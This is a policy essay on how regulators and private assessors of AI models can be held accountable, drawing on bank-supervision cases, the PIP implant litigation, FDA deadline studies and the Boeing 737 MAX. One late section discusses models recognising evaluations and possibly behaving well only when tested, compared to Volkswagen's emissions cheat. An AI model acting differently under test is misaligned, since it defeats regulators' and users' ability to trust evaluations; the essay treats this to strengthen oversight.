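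Germany was three years late in bringing the EU's deposit-guarantee directive into national law, and a German court awarded each customer the €20,000 that the directive guaranteed, then worth 39,450 marks. The largest deposit claim was for about 131,000 marks, so roughly 70 percent of it remained unpaid. The customers wanted the state to pay the rest because of poor supervision. But under German law the supervisor acted "only in the public interest", so it owed no duty to any particular depositor.

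The European Court of Justice accepted the German rule, provided that depositors received the guaranteed compensation. It held that none of the banking directives gave depositors a right to proper supervision, or to damages when supervision was inadequate (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-222/02*, 2004). The German court had assumed that the supervisor failed to act or acted too late, so the result did not depend on any doubt about the supervisor's conduct.

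The ruling mattered because lawsuits against supervisors were following most European bank failures, according to *Do not attack the watchdog! Banking supervisor's liability after Peter Paul* (2005). An AI regulator could expect similar lawsuits after a disaster, and a legislature could stop most of them by copying the German clause. It should do so only if it also guarantees victims a payment that does not depend on proving fault, which depositors had when they lost their claim against the supervisor. People harmed by AI have no such guarantee, and Scherer's fund would require them to win a negligence case first.

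The German state can be held liable in some fields. In December 2026 Germany's federal court ordered it to compensate people for harm from Covid vaccines, according to Euronews' *Vaccins anti-Covid* (2026).

For general-purpose models, the regulator is the European Commission, so victims would have to sue the EU itself, under similar conditions. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but the Commission's lawyers would cite *Paul* to argue that this general aim doesn't give individuals a right to have a model restricted. If legislators want victims to have that right, the act should grant it expressly.

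### Suing the official

In the United States, a federal employee who carelessly approves a dangerous model would not have to pay damages. Under a 1988 law, the government replaces the employee as defendant in a negligence suit over official work. The victim cannot sue the employee instead, even if an exception, such as the one for discretionary functions, bars the claim against the government.

An official who violates the Constitution has less protection. Officials generally lose their immunity if a reasonable person in their position would have known the act was illegal. LSU Law's *Discretionary Acts* traces this test to a 1982 Supreme Court case, *Harlow v. Fitzgerald*. But approving a model without enough evidence will rarely violate anyone's constitutional rights. Delaying a developer's application to punish its public criticism might do so, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that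 people cannot claim damages from federal officials for that kind of retaliation unless Congress allows it.

Germany's civil code makes officials liable for breaching a duty owed to another person, but its constitution in principle transfers that liability to the public body that employs them. Victims can therefore seek compensation from a defendant able to pay, and officials can make difficult decisions without risking their homes.

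English law offers a narrow claim for **misfeasance in public office**, which requires more than carelessness. The victim must prove either that an official used public power in order to hurt them, or that the official knew an act was unlawful and would probably cause harm, or was reckless about both.

Depositors sued the Bank of England for misfeasance in public office after regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, a bank riddled with fraud, in 1991. They accused Bank of England officials of wrongly licensing it and then leaving it open. They couldn't sue for negligence because a statute protected the Bank of England unless it had acted in bad faith. In 2001 the House of Lords voted three to two to let the case go to trial. The trial began in 2004, and the depositors abandoned the case in November 2005 without having proved misconduct by anyone.

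The case shows that misfeasance claims can be expensive, but misfeasance still sets a sensible limit on liability. It would cover a director who certified Larkspur's model knowing that the law required seven more weeks of tests and not caring whether hospitals suffered, or one who delayed a critic's application out of spite. A director who misread a test result would not be liable. Congress could create a similar claim under which the government pays the victim and recovers part of the money from the official. Broader personal liability would be a mistake because it would make officials even more willing to refuse approval.

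### The PIP breast implants

A private assessor has no sovereign immunity, so it should be easier to sue than a government regulator. The long litigation over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how uncertain the outcome of such a suit can be.

PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel, but it secretly filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Doctors noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often, and in 2010 the French authorities discovered the fraud. The company went out of business. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted telling employees to hide the evidence from inspectors, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

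The inspectors came from TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that PIP had chosen as its notified body. TÜV had to examine the design file for the implants and audit PIP's quality system, the procedures for making sure each implant matched the approved design. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined.

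Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that TÜV's certification work was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious.

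In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a case referred by Germany's top civil court, the European Court of Justice held that EU law on medical devices gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But a notified body did have to be alert, and if it saw evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court also held that notified bodies do their work to protect patients, but it left it to national law to decide whether patients can claim damages, as Palmer and Campbell explain in *Defective medical devices* (2017). Schmitt lost in Germany later that year.

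French courts were already dealing with much larger groups of claimants. In 2013 a court found TÜV liable, and in January 2014 an appeal court upheld interim payments of €3,000 each to about 1,700 women (Mediapart, *French court orders compensation for victims of faulty breast implants*). In July 2015 another appeal ruling cleared the firm, holding that it had "fulfilled its obligations" (DW, *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants*, 2015). The women then had to repay the money. France's highest court overturned that decision and ordered a retrial (Courthouse News, *French Court Overturns Breast Implant Ruling*). At the retrial in May 2021, a Paris court found TÜV negligent and ruled that about 2,700 women were due compensation (DW, *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants*, 2021).

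In a second case, a court in Toulon awarded 20,000 claimants in 14 countries €3,000 each, about €60 million in total, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay that amount to more than 13,000 women. It held that TÜV should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel that PIP bought and the number of implants it made, DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported.

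Courts then had to work out individual losses. In February 2023, 13 years after the fraud was discovered, the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, or €16,555 on average, according to The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Their lawyers expected other victims to use the ruling as a benchmark.

TÜV maintained, with some justification, that others were to blame. Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that France's highest court recognised the firm as a victim of PIP's fraud in the criminal case. But an assessor's job includes looking for deception, so it can be a victim of fraud and still have been careless.

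The German and French courts disagreed mainly about what should have made TÜV suspicious. The German courts thought TÜV had no reason to open the purchase records because nothing looked wrong, but the evidence was in those records. If assessors have to investigate only after they see a warning sign, they have an incentive not to look for one. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device manufacturers at least once every five years.

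An AI statute should likewise require some checks even when nobody suspects wrongdoing. An assessor could compare a developer's reported safety tests with its computing logs, much as TÜV could have compared the amount of gel bought with the number of implants made. If Larkspur reported 10,000 hours of tests but the logs showed 2,000, the assessor would know something was wrong without having to judge the model.

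### Insurance for notified bodies

A right to damages is of little use against a small assessor with no money. Article 31 of the EU's AI Act therefore requires notified bodies to carry "appropriate liability insurance", unless their member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessments itself. The old medical-device rules had a similar requirement.

A notified body's insurance pays only if a national court holds that body responsible, and after *Schmitt*, courts in different countries may disagree about whether it is. The act also sets no minimum amount of cover. The insurance doesn't help people harmed by most general-purpose models, because notified bodies assess certain high-risk systems and don't certify frontier models as such.

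The terms of an insurance policy can matter as much as the sum it covers. PIP's own insurance covered only women who had their operations in France, and a German patient failed to overturn that limit in the EU's top court (DW, *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants*). A similar limit would make little sense for a model used across the world. Regulators should set a minimum sum and require cover wherever the model is on sale and for several years after an assessment, because harm may appear long after the assessor has closed.

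### Immunity for assessors under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would shield assessors from lawsuits instead of insuring them. Section 5(q) of the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would bar anyone from suing a licensed IVO for loss resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it had assessed. The immunity would apply under federal and state law but would not protect the developer.

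The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that law, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The victim must prove all three by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. An IVO that followed the act and the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations cannot be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

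Supporters can make a strong practical argument. Suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year from assessing a model that has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of contributing to a $50 billion disaster. If a court would make the IVO pay a tenth of the loss, its expected cost would be $5 million a year, a quarter of its fees. No insurer is likely to offer the $5 billion of cover it would need. Small non-profit evaluators could not take the work, and large firms would prefer safer clients. The law would then require assessments that nobody was willing to do. People could still sue the developer, which controls the model and earns far more from it.

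This justifies a limit on liability, but section 5(q) goes much further. The French courts found TÜV negligent, and nobody showed that it wanted PIP's fraud to succeed. Under the bill's standard, the women would have recovered nothing from TÜV. An IVO that ignored obvious gaps in a developer's logs would also escape liability.

The bill also protects assessors most when the harm is greatest. An IVO whose carelessness contributed to a $900 million cyberattack, just short of the bill's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, could probably face an ordinary negligence suit, though it would argue that the loss was related to a catastrophic risk. If the damage reached $1.1 billion, the IVO would be immune. The exception to this immunity covers only death and serious physical injury, so a hospital group that lost all its computer systems could not sue even an IVO that had deliberately falsified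 its report.

An injured patient would also struggle to sue the IVO. To defeat the IVO's request to dismiss the case, the patient would need specific facts about what its staff knew, but could not demand documents from the IVO until the court had ruled on that request. The bill's secrecy rules keep those facts in confidential reports. FRONTIER copies the immunity in the 2005 law but not the accompanying public compensation programme for people injured by the products that law covers.

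Congress could replace the immunity with a cap on liability. An IVO would be liable for negligence, including property damage, up to $200 million, and would have to carry insurance for that amount. A public fund would compensate victims for losses above the cap. With the same 0.1 percent yearly chance of disaster, and a one-in-four chance that a court would hold the IVO liable, the insurer would expect to pay $50,000 a year. It would charge several times that because the risk is uncertain, but an IVO earning $20 million could afford it.

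A cap would do less for deterrence. If better monitoring cost the IVO $2 million a year, an expected liability of $50,000 would not persuade it to pay for that monitoring. The insurer might insist on some precautions, and a lawsuit would make the assessment file public. But an IVO has more to fear from losing its licence, because its whole income depends on it.

### Discipline through licences

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a system of licensed private regulators. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would compete to sell oversight, and companies would have to buy it from one of them. To get a licence, a private regulator would have to show that its methods achieve those outcomes. It could monitor companies and penalise violations, so it would have more power than an IVO, which can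 only assess, recommend and report.

Licensing makes the private regulator answer for results without requiring each victim to sue. It also lets legislators decide how much risk is acceptable while specialists develop better ways of measuring it. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to bring investment in monitoring technology that a government would be unlikely to build. They accept that the model will not suit every problem.

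Judging private regulators by outcomes works much better for frequent harms than for catastrophes. A government can count how many fraudulent payments a bank lets through each month and compare one private regulator with another. But suppose a careless independent verification organization (IVO) has five clients, each with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of disaster, while a careful competitor has cut the chance to 0.05 percent for each of its five clients. The first disaster would take 200 years on average under the careless IVO and 400 under the careful one, so their records would probably look identical for decades.

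The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence on several grounds that don't depend on a disaster, including a misleading assessment plan, a serious departure from the plan, a loss of independence and obsolete methods. An IVO must also lose its licence if a model it verified exceeds the acceptable level of risk, even if the IVO was not negligent. The only exception is if the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. An IVO can therefore protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, and officials may then miss the serious ones.

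Someone therefore has to find bad assessments before they cause harm. The bill lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to check an earlier one, and the statute should require this for a random sample of assessments every year. Officials could also plant known faults in a test version of a model and see which IVOs find them. If an IVO missed eight faults out of ten, the government would have grounds for action within months.

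Officials may also hesitate to use revocation. If only three IVOs could assess the largest developers, closing one would leave its clients without an assessor and give the other two more work than they could handle. The bill provides no smaller punishment. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that break the verification rules. Lying to federal officials is already a crime, but the bill sets no fines for IVOs, even those that knowingly mislead the government. Congress should add fines, temporary bans on new clients and the power to make an IVO repeat a poor assessment at its own expense, so that officials can punish an IVO without closing it.

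## Testing whether the checks would deter rushed certification

An agency head who approves a model too early benefits within days, but any resulting failure may come years later, when somebody else runs the agency. Fines, lawsuits and hearings deter rushed certification only if the prospect of them outweighs that early benefit when the agency head signs the approval.

### When a leader gains by rushing

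A self-interested leader rushes certification when D is greater than p × b × L, where D is the leader's loss from delay, p is the chance of serious failure that rushing adds, b is the chance that the leader takes the blame if the model fails, and L is the leader's loss from that blame.

Larkspur's application can serve as the example again, with invented numbers. The director can stop testing after five weeks or finish all twelve. The White House wants the model released, and waiting seven more weeks carries a 3 percent chance of dismissal. Dismissal would cost the director $1 million in earnings and reputation, so D is 3 percent of that, or $30,000.

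Skipping the seven weeks adds two percentage points to the chance of a $500 million attack. If the attack comes, the director has only a one-in-four chance of being blamed, because he or she may have left by then or may be able to blame Larkspur or the staff. Being blamed would cost the director $1 million. The expected penalty for rushing is therefore $5,000, which leaves the director $25,000 ahead.

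The public's expected losses rise by $10 million. If a seven-week delay would have cost Larkspur and its customers $3 million, rushing leaves society $7 million worse off.

| Change to the example | Cost of delay to the director | Chance of blame | Cost of blame | Expected penalty | Director's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | 25% | $1 million | $5,000 | Rush |
| Published test records and an outside investigator | $30,000 | 75% | $1 million | $15,000 | Rush |
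| Harsher personal penalty | $30,000 | 25% | $3 million | $15,000 | Rush |
| Both of these | $30,000 | 75% | $3 million | $45,000 | Wait |
| Twelve weeks of tests required by law | $3,000 | 25% | $1 million | $5,000 | Wait |

Even if the director were certain to be blamed for a failure, the expected penalty would rise only to $20,000, which would not be enough on its own to deter rushed certification. Because failures are rare, a penalty that depends on one has to be very large to outweigh the immediate pressure on the director. A legal minimum review time works better because the director can tell the White House that the law forbids an earlier decision.

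Among the other checks, dismissal and impeachment give the director more to lose from being blamed for a failure, but a president who can dismiss the director at will can also make delay riskier for the director. Court review can hurt a director before anything fails, because judges may cancel a certificate over skipped tests, though people endangered by an approval can seldom sue. Developer liability gives Larkspur less reason to press for an early answer. An emergency order limits the damage after a failure but barely changes the director's incentives.

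Most officials also care whether people get hurt, which the formula leaves out. But the formula also assumes that the director knows how much danger rushing adds, and that is hard to learn from experience. A director who rushed 20 such models would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no extra failure, and might conclude that the last seven weeks of tests were unnecessary.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

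Medicines provide the best evidence on haste, because drug regulators work to fixed deadlines and approved drugs have safety records. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted review deadlines and a goal of meeting them 90% of the time. Since 1997 the deadline has been six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. If the agency missed its goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

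In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons. They also had 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 3.3 times the odds that the maker would stop selling one form of the drug. Because withdrawals are rare, the withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

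FDA officials disputed the study's data. Carpenter admitted that his team had "omitted four or five of the black box warnings" but said the agency had missed many as well, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. The original study had found safety problems in 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline and 3 percent of other drugs. The revision raised the rate for other drugs to 5 percent and still found a link between approval near a deadline and safety problems.

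A later and larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), used 1,034 drugs to show how review deadlines changed the timing of approvals. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen almost twelvefold. Before 1992, approvals were less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth. Once reviewers had missed a deadline, they had much less reason to hurry, because the drug could no longer count towards the yearly goal.

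The safety analysis covered 337 drugs approved after the 1992 law. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. FDA advisory committee records suggested that reviewers under time pressure cut short their work on labels and on managing known risks. A rushed reviewer may therefore approve a useful drug but leave out a warning that doctors need.

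The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected this result too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argued that the study contained errors and left out obvious explanations, and that with clean data the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported on a 2017 study of more than 200 drugs in which FDA researchers found that approval close to the deadline did not predict later warnings or withdrawals. But only 11 of those drugs had been withdrawn, so the 2017 study could easily have missed a real effect. The FDA's staff also had an interest in clearing their own agency.

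In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings before and after the 1992 law. This does not settle the argument about deadlines, because the same law paid for more reviewers, who may have improved the average review even if deadlines made some reviews worse. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

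Regulators also seem to rush when no law sets a date. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia granted 18.6 percent of their approvals in December. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs.

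The researchers found no sign that December's drugs were more novel, or that companies timed risky applications to arrive then. Their data are imperfect because anyone can report an adverse effect and popular drugs attract more reports. The December estimate for the United States was only marginally significant once they compared drugs for the same disease and year. But the pattern also appeared in Europe, and it does not depend on a handful of withdrawals.

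Cohen and colleagues were not sure that rushing harmed the public overall, because patients may gain from getting drugs sooner. They explained that tired officials finish pending work by approving drugs rather than refusing them because everyone can count approvals immediately, whereas side effects take years to appear and nobody sees the injuries that a refusal prevented.

Deadlines clearly bunch approvals together and probably make some of them less safe, though the size of that effect is uncertain. An AI regulator should expect problems at least as serious, because a model's review may last weeks rather than months, and losing a few days would cut a larger share of it.

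Products can sometimes reach approval sooner without a less thorough review. Under the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy programme, senior officials advise companies on trial design from an early stage. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) summarises a study which found that the programme cut late-stage development time by 23 percent and that the drugs were as safe as similar ones. An AI regulator could copy this by agreeing on tests with a developer before training ends.

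### The FDA's fast-review vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a programme for faster drug reviews. A company with a voucher could expect a decision in one to two months instead of six or more, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. Products qualified by serving one of five national priorities, including lower prices and manufacturing in the United States, neither of which is evidence that a drug is safe enough to review in eight weeks.

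The FDA kept its usual approval standards and let companies submit parts of an application early, so the shortened review period did not cover all the work. Review teams made their own recommendations and then discussed them with a council of senior officials. The agency said the ordinary drug centres still made the final decisions.

Public Citizen objected in its *Comments to the FDA about the Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* that Congress had not authorised the scheme, that the reviews were dangerously short and that political appointees were involved. RAPS's *DIA* reported that Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

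Some of the drugs deserved a fast review. A Johnson & Johnson combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, had cut deaths by 54 percent in a late-stage trial, and it won approval about three months after receiving a voucher. But BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reports that the reasons for choosing other products remained unclear.

Makary left in May 2026, five months after the first approval. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the agency had awarded 22 vouchers by then and has awarded none since, though the health department says the pilot continues. *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reports that experts had consistently questioned how officials chose the winners.

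It is too early to know whether these drugs are less safe, since serious warnings often come years after approval. By then, the person who set the timetable will have been out of the job for most of the time when blame could matter. The FDA's openness has also proved fragile. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency also seemed to have paused publishing refusal letters, a practice no statute had required it to start.

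### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new fuel-efficient Airbus. It promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would need little retraining, and agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator sessions. These commitments gave Boeing a strong reason to play down anything new in the cockpit.

One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know about the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

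The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. In a Boeing survey that month, 39 percent of respondents in these roles said they felt undue pressure. A House committee that investigated the plane in 2020 found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists over the protection of the rudder cables.

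The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason, bringing the death toll to 346. China and the EU grounded the plane before the United States did.

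Boeing lost more than $20 billion and could not deliver the plane for about 20 months. It dismissed its chief executive, who left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking that agreement but made another deal with it. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025. A jury acquitted the one Boeing pilot whom prosecutors charged.

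The FAA's officials fared better. The administrator at the time of certification had finished his term nine months before the first crash, and prosecutors charged nobody at the agency. The FAA lost standing abroad, and European regulators insisted on their own review before letting the plane return. Mukunda, citing Peter Robison's book *Flying Blind*, blames a relaxed regulatory regime that Boeing had lobbied for. If so, Boeing suffered far more from the weaker checks it had sought than any official did.

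In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it and sets penalties for managers who pressure them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS. The act also bars the FAA from paying staff bonuses for meeting a manufacturer's schedule, so reviewers have less to lose financially from a delay.

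However, the act kept delegation and created a new deadline by requiring planes certified after December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting the crew. Boeing could not finish two more versions of the MAX in time, so Congress exempted them from the deadline and required other safety improvements. That was better than forcing the FAA to choose between a rushed certificate and a costly redesign, but it also showed manufacturers that Congress may move a deadline for them.

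### Whether liability makes officials careful or defensive

If the state had to pay for crashes like these, officials might check aircraft more thoroughly, but they might also refuse or delay anything unfamiliar. Research on public bodies gives some support for both effects.

In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where active-duty service members cannot sue over poor care but other patients can. Spending on inpatients was about 5 percent lower when doctors were immune from lawsuits, with no measurable harm to patients' health. The threat of lawsuits had apparently led government doctors to order extra care that did little good.

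By contrast, *Caparo under Fire* (Hartshorne, Smith and Everton, 2000) found little sign of defensive practice among fire brigades after an English court exposed them to some negligence claims in 1997. But a fire crew cannot protect itself by refusing to attend a fire, the way a regulator can by refusing a certificate.

The people who could change a decision may also pay none of the damages. *Police Indemnification* (Schwartz, 2014) found that American police officers personally paid 0.02 percent of the money that plaintiffs won in civil rights cases against them. The US Treasury pays most awards against federal agencies from a central fund, so a lawsuit over a bad certificate would usually not reduce the regulator's own budget. Because federal employees also have immunity, a damages claim would compensate victims but add little to the director's expected penalty.

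Charging the regulator's budget would strengthen the incentive in a harmful way, because the agency would lose testers just after a failure. Liability for skipping a required test is safer because staff can protect themselves by running the test. Under general liability for bad outcomes, their only sure protection is to refuse certification.

### How reputation shapes the FDA

Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) offers a different explanation of why the FDA is often careful despite little threat of being sued. He argues that the agency's power depends on how competent doctors, companies, patients and politicians think it is, and that its officials work to protect that image.

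The thalidomide case did most to create it. When an American company applied to sell the sedative in 1960, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence despite pressure from the company. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and Congress gave the FDA stronger powers. Kelsey had become a public hero while still in her job, which almost never happens to someone who prevents a harm.

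Concern for its reputation can also push a regulator to move faster. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments, and officials who had feared approving a bad drug now also had to fear blame for delay. Carpenter and colleagues describe review deadlines as setting an agency's reputation for promptness against its reputation for sound judgement. A missed deadline is visible at once and certain to be penalised, while damage to a reputation for sound judgement builds slowly, if at all.

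A new AI regulator would lack the protective reputation that the FDA earned by refusing to approve thalidomide. A few developers, all wanting quick answers, would follow its work most closely. Publishing test records would help hospitals, insurers and outside researchers follow it too, so that they could recognize careful work before a disaster made its value obvious.

### When the evaluator runs out of time

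OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would require CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, developers "should be permitted to deploy without penalty".

The proposal addresses a real problem, since an evaluator with no deadline could block a model by never finishing. OpenAI would also wait until CAISI had enough expertise before making evaluation compulsory. But Khan points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She expects a shortage of experts to limit CAISI more than a shortage of computing power, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one.

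Release by default also gives the evaluator's director an easy way to avoid blame. A director who doubts a model but fears the White House can let the deadline pass without signing anything. The developer would normally have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them, but an unfinished evaluation may leave nothing to publish. Several developers could also unintentionally make a missed deadline more likely by submitting large models in the same week.

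Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. Anthropic's rival plan goes further and would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. That would give the evaluation force, but it would also raise the stakes of every decision and so the pressure on whoever makes it.

Competition between companies adds to that pressure. Larkspur might accept twelve weeks of tests if its main rival faced the same wait, but not if the rival could finish in five. Setting the same minimum testing period for every developer removes this complaint. It also protects the regulator, because a company that wants an exception has to explain why its competitors should not get one.

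A national rule cannot do the same for rivalry between countries. In its blueprint, OpenAI expects AI that speeds up its own development to "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations". The US cut its review window from 90 days in a draft order to 30 in the signed version before any model had gone through it. Under similar pressure, Russia approved its Sputnik V Covid vaccine in August 2020, before large-scale trials had tested whether it worked.

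The United States handled the same race better. On 11 December 2020, nine days after Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine, the White House chief of staff told the FDA's commissioner to authorise it that day or resign, according to the Washington Post. The commissioner disputed the account, and the FDA authorised the vaccine that evening. By then the large trial had produced enough data to meet a standard the agency had published in October, which called for about two months of safety data on the typical volunteer. Political pressure could still change the hour of the decision, but the evidence had already been collected.

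### Faults that more testing time may miss

A regulator that doesn't rush can still certify a dangerous model if the model behaves differently when tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not yet as well as people could.

This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a model will act with real users, though it does not prove that models behave better when they suspect a test.

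Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Larkspur's model does something dangerous in 1 percent of tasks, but never when it suspects a test. The regulator runs 1,000 test tasks. If the model never suspected a test, staff would almost certainly see the fault. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of tasks, only 40 tasks can reveal the fault, and staff have a 67 percent chance of missing it. Doubling the tests to 2,000 still leaves a 45 percent chance of missing it.

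Volkswagen deliberately created a similar problem for car regulators. From 2009 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls. Longer tests in the same laboratory would have produced the same clean results. Researchers discovered the high emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads.

An AI regulator needs something like those road tests. It could build tasks from records of real use, with private details removed, and compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. It should also publish how often a model appeared to suspect a test, so that readers can judge how far to trust a good result.

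Poor tests also weaken the case against rushing. If seven more weeks of the same tests would find almost nothing, the director is right to think skipping them adds little risk. A legal minimum for testing is useful only if the tests can find the faults that matter.

### Remedies aimed at haste

A ban on approval by default should come first, because it has few drawbacks and prevents the worst result of a missed deadline. After a missed deadline, the application would stay open, and the regulator would have to publish the reason for the delay and a new date within 30 days. If it missed the new date too, the developer could go to court. Unlike the FDA's fees, the regulator's funding should not depend on its record of meeting deadlines. Weekly public updates after a missed deadline would also keep staff from setting the application aside, as FDA reviewers seem to have done once their deadlines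 had passed.

**Minimum review times** do most to help a director resist pressure. The rules should still put more weight on required tests than on a required number of weeks, since an idle regulator could let the time pass without learning anything. Some tests do need time, such as watching an AI agent work on a long project. Minor updates and urgent repairs would be exempt, but the regulator should publish its reason for each exemption the same day.

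**Staff dissent rights** work best before approval, because an objection published afterwards raises the chance of blame but does not keep the model off the market. If a tester certifies that a required test is incomplete or that managers have misreported a result, a panel outside the approval chain should have 14 days to review the file. Limiting these reviews to one per application would stop a hostile employee from delaying approval endlessly. The FAA specialists who objected to the 737 MAX's rudder cables had no comparable way to force an outside review before certification.

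Cohen and colleagues propose a similar "holding tank" for drugs, in which regulators would re-examine some approvals from busy periods before the drugs went on sale. They also suggest limiting a month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months. That limit would make no sense for an AI regulator that approves ten models a year, because two approvals in one month could exceed it. But the regulator could easily re-examine any approval granted in the last few days before a deadline or a holiday.

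Staged release can reveal faults that tests miss. A laboratory test of 1,000 tasks would miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses 99 percent of the time. If 20 early customers used the system a total of 10,000 times a day, the fault would probably appear within a few weeks. The developer would also earn some money during that time, so it would press less hard for a full launch.

But early customers are usually respectable firms, and they may never try what a criminal would. Officials could also reward friends when choosing the customers. Staged release should therefore follow the required tests rather than replace them, and it offers no protection when the developer publishes the model's weights.

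The power to withdraw approval matters when the other checks have failed, but officials may be slow to use it. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA had an estimate of many more deaths and the power to ground the plane, yet it waited. The power can even encourage rushed certification if a director tells doubtful staff that they can always withdraw the model's approval later.

A separate official with access to incident reports and the original test file should therefore decide whether to withdraw a certificate. Within a few days of a serious incident, that official should have to either suspend the certificate or publish reasons for leaving it in force. The official would have no earlier approval to defend, and would have to decide while the person who granted the certificate was probably still in office.
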